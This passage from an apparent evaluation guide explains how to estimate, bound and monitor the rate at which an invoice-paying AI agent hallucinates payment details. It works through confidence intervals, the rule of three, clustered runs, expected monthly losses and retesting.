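
In the invoice example, b = 108, c = 4 and n = 200, so the risk difference is 52 percentage points, give or take 7. With the same proportions, 50 pairs would give a margin of 15 points and 800 pairs a margin of about 4. About 200 pairs for each kind of error is a reasonable start, but comparing two similar agents takes many more.

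The pairs should come from different tasks. Running 20 invoices ten times each also gives 200 pairs, but they are weaker evidence about other invoices, and the formula would give too small a margin.

### How to record recovery

A single recovery rate hides whether the agent noticed the error in time. He and colleagues distinguish three outcomes, which the evaluator should count separately:

| Outcome | In the invoice run |
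|---|---|
| Prevention | The agent notices the wrong number before it uses it |
| Revision | The agent pays, then tells the user that the account was wrong |
| Repair | The agent or the company gets the money back |

These measures can disagree. By the end of the reservation test, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the contrary evidence late had stopped repeating the false report, but 14 of the 17 that relied on the report after seeing the evidence still endorsed it. A score based only on the final message would have favoured the first group, although its agents had also made a false claim to the user or acted on one.

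For each run with a planted error, the evaluator should record the steps at which the error entered, contrary evidence first appeared, the agent first used the false value, and the agent first corrected it, along with any irreversible actions in between.

If the company adds a recovery measure, such as repeating the bank lookup before each payment, the evaluator can test it in the same way by continuing each run with and without it. Xiao and colleagues count rescues, where the measure turns a failure into a success, separately from harms, where it turns a success into a failure. A net gain of 3 runs in 100 could mean 3 rescues and no harms, or 10 rescues and 7 harms. The evaluator should also test the measure on runs without a planted error, because most real runs won't contain such an error.

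## Estimating the risk and keeping the estimate current

To decide whether to let an agent pay its invoices, a company needs to know how many wrong payments to expect each month, how far off that number could be, and what would make it out of date. A list of counts is not enough to make that decision.

### Choosing the rate to report

Suppose an evaluator audits 1,000 runs of the invoice agent, each on a different invoice from ordinary work. Each run has 8 steps and 10 claims or actions. The evaluator finds 36 original hallucinations, each at a different step, across 30 runs. In 5 runs, a made-up detail such as an account number ends up in a payment request.

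| Rate | Calculation | Result | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per claim or action | 36 of 10,000 | 0.36% | Comparing messages or reports of different lengths |
| Per step | 36 of 8,000 | 0.45% | Comparing stages of a run |
| Per run | 30 of 1,000 | 3% | Planning how much work people will have to check |
| Runs where a made-up detail reaches a payment request | 5 of 1,000 | 0.5% | Estimating losses |

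All four figures are correct, but the highest is about eight times the lowest, so a seller could quote 0.36% and a critic 3%. The evaluator should report the rate for harmful actions first, then the others with their denominators. If the agent does several kinds of harm, the evaluator should report a separate rate for each severity grade.

The evaluator also has to state the stage of the process at which the count was taken. Here the count covers payment requests before approval, so the effect of approval can be included later without being counted twice.

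### Putting an interval around the rate

With only five cases, the true rate could be well above or below 0.5%. The usual 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of runs. Here it gives 0.06% to 0.94%.

That formula is unreliable for small samples and rare events. If the audit had found no cases, the interval would have had no width at all, as if the evaluator were certain that the rate was zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested it on simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is:

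(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, p = 0.005 and n = 1,000, the interval is 0.21% to 1.17%. The upper end is more than twice the measured rate.

If a judge scored the runs, the evaluator should first correct for the judge's errors, which widens the interval. Having the same judge rate an item again adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one test.

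### When the test finds nothing

If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record. For small rates, the solution is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
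| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To support a claim that an agent hallucinates in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, evaluators need about 3,000 runs with no hallucinations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact number as 2,995. Kaur works for a security company's research lab, but the calculation is standard in medical statistics.

One failure raises the upper bound on the hallucination rate to about 4.7/n, so 3,000 runs with a single hallucination support only the claim that the rate is below about 0.16%. The evaluator should fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs after a failure until the bound looks acceptable makes the stated 95% confidence wrong.

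A clean test record is also weaker evidence when errors can accumulate across runs. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how much weaker for agents attempting a dangerous task with four stages. In their example, an evaluator tests each stage ten times and the agent fails every time. If each failure in deployment sends the agent back to the start, these results support the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support that claim for only 10 attempts.

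The invoice agent could also keep "progress" of this kind. Suppose it saves a false account for Norfield and the approver blocks the payment, but nobody deletes the payee. The payment for Norfield's next invoice could then go to the same account. If approval has an independent 50% chance of catching each such payment, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. Deleting the payee after a blocked payment prevents later payments from using the saved false account.

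### When the same tasks run several times

The rule of three assumes independent runs, but five runs on one invoice tend to have the same result. The correction for this uses the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. Repeated runs are as informative as runs on new tasks when ρ = 0, and add no information when ρ = 1.

With m runs per task, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the total number of runs by it gives the effective number of independent runs. For 200 tasks run 5 times each with ρ = 0.5:

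1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 333

If all 1,000 runs are clean, the upper bound is therefore about 3/333, or 0.9%, rather than 0.3%. (This is an approximation, because the design effect describes the variance of an average rather than the chance of a clean record.)

| ρ | Design effect | Effective runs | Upper bound if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.30 | 2.2 | 455 | 0.7% |
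| 0.50 | 3 | 333 | 0.9% |
| 0.77 | 4.1 | 245 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 5 | 200 | 1.5% |

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.30 and 0.77 as the lowest and highest values of ρ for two search agents run 64 times on each GAIA question. Those values are for correct answers, so ρ for hallucinations may differ. A test that finds no hallucinations can't be used to estimate ρ either, because every run has the same result. The cautious choice is to set ρ to 1 and count only the 200 tasks.

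The correction also applies to the paired experiments with planted errors. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses the same formula for repeated pairs. With ρ = 0.5, running 20 invoices ten times each gives 200 pairs, which provide only as much information as about 36 independent pairs.

#### New tasks or the same tasks

How much the correction matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second needs a wider interval because the test contains only a sample of that population. In NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guide, some pairs of models differ significantly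 on the fixed test but not on the wider population. A company estimating accuracy on next month's invoices needs the wider interval.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 99 coding problems, which 16 models each attempted five times with each of two prompts. The median ρ was 0.744. A Wilson interval that treated all the runs as independent was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for the same 99 problems. These runs were single replies, but agent runs have the same problem. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which covers 15 tasks with five runs each, intervals that ignored the repetition typically needed to be about 1.5 times as wide.

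Shared material can have the same effect even when no task repeats. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Invoices from one supplier share a format and a database record, so an evaluator with 200 invoices from 20 suppliers should treat the supplier as the unit when calculating the standard error.

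A bootstrap handles this without a formula. The evaluator draws tasks (or suppliers) at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of each one, and recalculates the rate. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. The method fails when the runs contain no hallucinations, because every draw then gives a rate of zero.

For a fixed number of runs, more tasks are nearly always better than more repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to divide 400 runs when results vary much more between tasks than between repeated runs. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. One of their recommended formulas treats repeated runs as independent, so it should not be copied. Zhou and colleagues calculate that even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%. They suggest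 two or three runs per task in a pilot, mainly to measure ρ.

#### What official guidance covers

Government guidance supports reporting uncertainty but leaves much of the work on agents to the evaluator. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a 2026 draft that covers language models and agents. According to Executive Gov, a trade publication, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against applying results beyond the test's intended scope. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government evaluators, does not cover agent evaluations or how to interpret results, though many of its practices apply to agents.

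### From a rate to expected harm

The company processes 10,000 invoices a month. If 0.5% of runs put a made-up detail in a payment request and approval catches half of those, the expected number of wrong payments is:

10,000 × 0.005 × (1 − 0.5) = 25 a month

At an average of $2,360 each, the monthly loss is $59,000 before the company recovers anything. The average doesn't show the large individual losses, so the evaluator should also report how the audited amounts varied.

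Each input is uncertain, so each row of the table changes one input and keeps the other two at their best estimates. The approval rate comes from a small test in which approvers caught 10 of 20 requests with planted errors.

| Input | Best estimate | Plausible range | Wrong payments a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a month | 10,000 | 9,000–11,000 | 23–28 |
| Runs with a made-up detail in a payment request | 0.5% | 0.21–1.17% | 11–58 |
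| Share caught by approval | 50% | 30–70% | 15–35 |

The hallucination rate matters most here, so the company should spend next on auditing more runs. Finding 20 cases in 4,000 runs would give the same 0.5% rate but narrow the range to 16–39 wrong payments. Oversampling invoices with missing bank details and weighting the results could narrow the range as much with fewer runs.

If nobody has tested the approvers, the share of wrong payments they catch could be anything from 0 to 100%, so between 0 and 50 could go through each month. There is little public evidence on how often people catch an agent's invented details, and the rate depends on what the approver can see. Approvers who see only the payment details will probably catch almost none, so about 50 wrong payments would go through each month. If the screen also showed the empty bank lookup and approvers caught 90%, about 5 would go through,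 with no change to the agent.

Several inputs can be wrong at once. The company would make 82 wrong payments a month if the hallucination rate were 1.17% and 30% of hallucinations were caught, but 6 if the rate were 0.21% and 70% were caught. Both inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes at the same time, so a simulation that draws each input at random gives a more useful range.

A test that finds no errors may still leave more risk than the company can accept. After 1,000 error-free runs on different invoices, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.3%, which still allows up to 15 wrong payments a month if approval catches half of the errors.

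Comparing the agent with the current process helps the company decide. Sending 25 payments a month to wrong accounts would be an improvement if its clerks already send 40, but not if they send 2.

### Where an estimate stops applying

Kaur points out that a measured failure rate depends on the test procedure, scoring rule and choice of cases as well as the model. Several tempting shortcuts don't account for this.

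| Measured on | Not valid for | Why | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that provoke hallucination | Ordinary work | The evaluator chose how often data would be missing | Weight each situation by its share of real work |
| Eight-step runs | 40-step runs | The risk per step can change, and some risks arise only once per task | Test runs of the expected length |
| One harness | Another harness | Prompts, tool formats and rules for ending a run affect fabrication | Rerun a sample in the new harness |
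| Frozen moments | Complete runs | The agent might never reach that moment, or might recover after it | Let some of the runs finish |
| One team's approvers | Another team's | They see different evidence and have different amounts of time | Test the new approvers with planted errors |

More runs don't fix any of these problems. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state formally that their guarantee holds only if the agent is never more likely to pass a stage in use than in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the run. They assume this condition holds, and their audit can't check it.

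Comparing two harnesses requires repeated runs of each, since single runs could differ by chance. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) separates harness differences from chance variation by running many configurations several times each, for a total of 2,160 runs per task.

### What to put in the report

A reader should be able to recalculate the main figures and see when they no longer apply. The report needs:

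1. The definition of hallucination, including how scorers treated claims that were true but unsupported.
2. The exact versions and settings of the model, prompts, tools and harness, and the approval process around them.
3. Where the tasks came from, how many there were, how often each one ran, and any weights.
4. The counts and denominators behind every rate, with separate rates for each grade of harm.
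5. The interval for each main rate, the method, the unit treated as independent, and the value of ρ if the calculation used one.
6. Who or what scored the runs, the scorer's measured error rates, and the results before and after correction.
7. The expected harm, with the range and evidence for each input.
8. The situations the test left out, and the changes that would require a new test.

For the invoice agent, the main finding could read:

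"In 1,000 invoices chosen at random from September, the agent put a made-up detail in 5 payment requests (0.5%, 95% interval 0.2% to 1.2%). At 10,000 invoices a month, with approval catching about half of these errors, we expect about 25 wrong payments a month. The range is 11 to 58, counting only the uncertainty in the agent's error rate. These figures apply only to the current model, prompts, tools and approval screen."

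### When to test again

The company should retest before it uses a new model, prompt, tool or harness. It should also retest when the work changes, for example when the agent starts to handle foreign suppliers, and when the approval process changes. Model providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the company should use a fixed version where it can.

Old and new versions should attempt the same tasks, because a paired comparison removes much of the variation between tasks. By Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance of the difference if the two versions' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. NAAIMES also recommends keeping the scoring criteria and graders the same across versions. If the judge has changed too, the evaluator can rescore the old version's saved traces.

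Small changes take many runs to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of a benchmark for each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

Changes are even harder to detect when hallucinations are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hallucination rate from 0.5% to 1%, an evaluator needs about 4,700 ordinary invoices for each version. But if the new version also doubles fabrication on invoices with missing bank details, from 20% to 40%, about 80 of those invoices for each version are enough. Tests that provoke hallucination therefore suit a quick check after every change.

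### Watching the agent in use

Tests before release can't cover every change that happens in live use. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers for NIST and held three workshops with over 250 participants. They found broad agreement that companies should monitor AI systems after release, but no settled methods for doing so. Participants asked how often to check a system and how large a change should trigger a review. The correct answers needed to check live cases are often late, expensive or missing.

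The evidence-based definition avoids part of that last problem, since an auditor needs only the trace. Three kinds of monitoring suit the invoice agent.

A program that compares each payment's account number with the supplier database takes little compute, so it can check all 10,000 runs. It won't catch invented details that it isn't written to look for.

At the pace assumed earlier for short business tasks, one person can audit a random sample of 300 live runs in about 17 hours a month. If 3% of runs contain a hallucination, the sample should include about 9. The company could investigate whenever it finds 16 or more. If the rate stayed at 3%, chance would cause an investigation in about 2% of months. If the rate doubled to 6%, the company would have about a 72% chance of investigating in the first month and a 92% chance of doing so within two. The same sample would include only one or two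 runs with a made-up detail in a payment request, too few to track that rate.

The company can track changes in the work by counting empty bank lookups, new suppliers and unusually long runs, which doesn't require labelling any hallucinations. In the earlier example, if the share of invoices missing bank details rose from 2% to 4% and the fabrication rates for invoices with and without those details stayed the same, the overall rate would rise from 1.2% to 1.6% even though the agent hadn't changed.

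The approvers need monitoring too, since people may check less carefully after months of correct requests. Each month, the company can add a few dummy requests with wrong account numbers to the approval queue and block payment on any that are approved. If the share of wrong requests that approvers catch fell from 50% to 25%, the expected number of wrong payments would rise from 25 to about 38 a month. An audit of the agent alone would not detect this change.

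Actual wrong payments are also evidence, but their number varies by chance. If the average is 25 a month, most months will have between 16 and 35, so a month with 30 is no reason for alarm, but a month with 45 is. A low count is less informative, because the company may not yet have heard from the suppliers it failed to pay.
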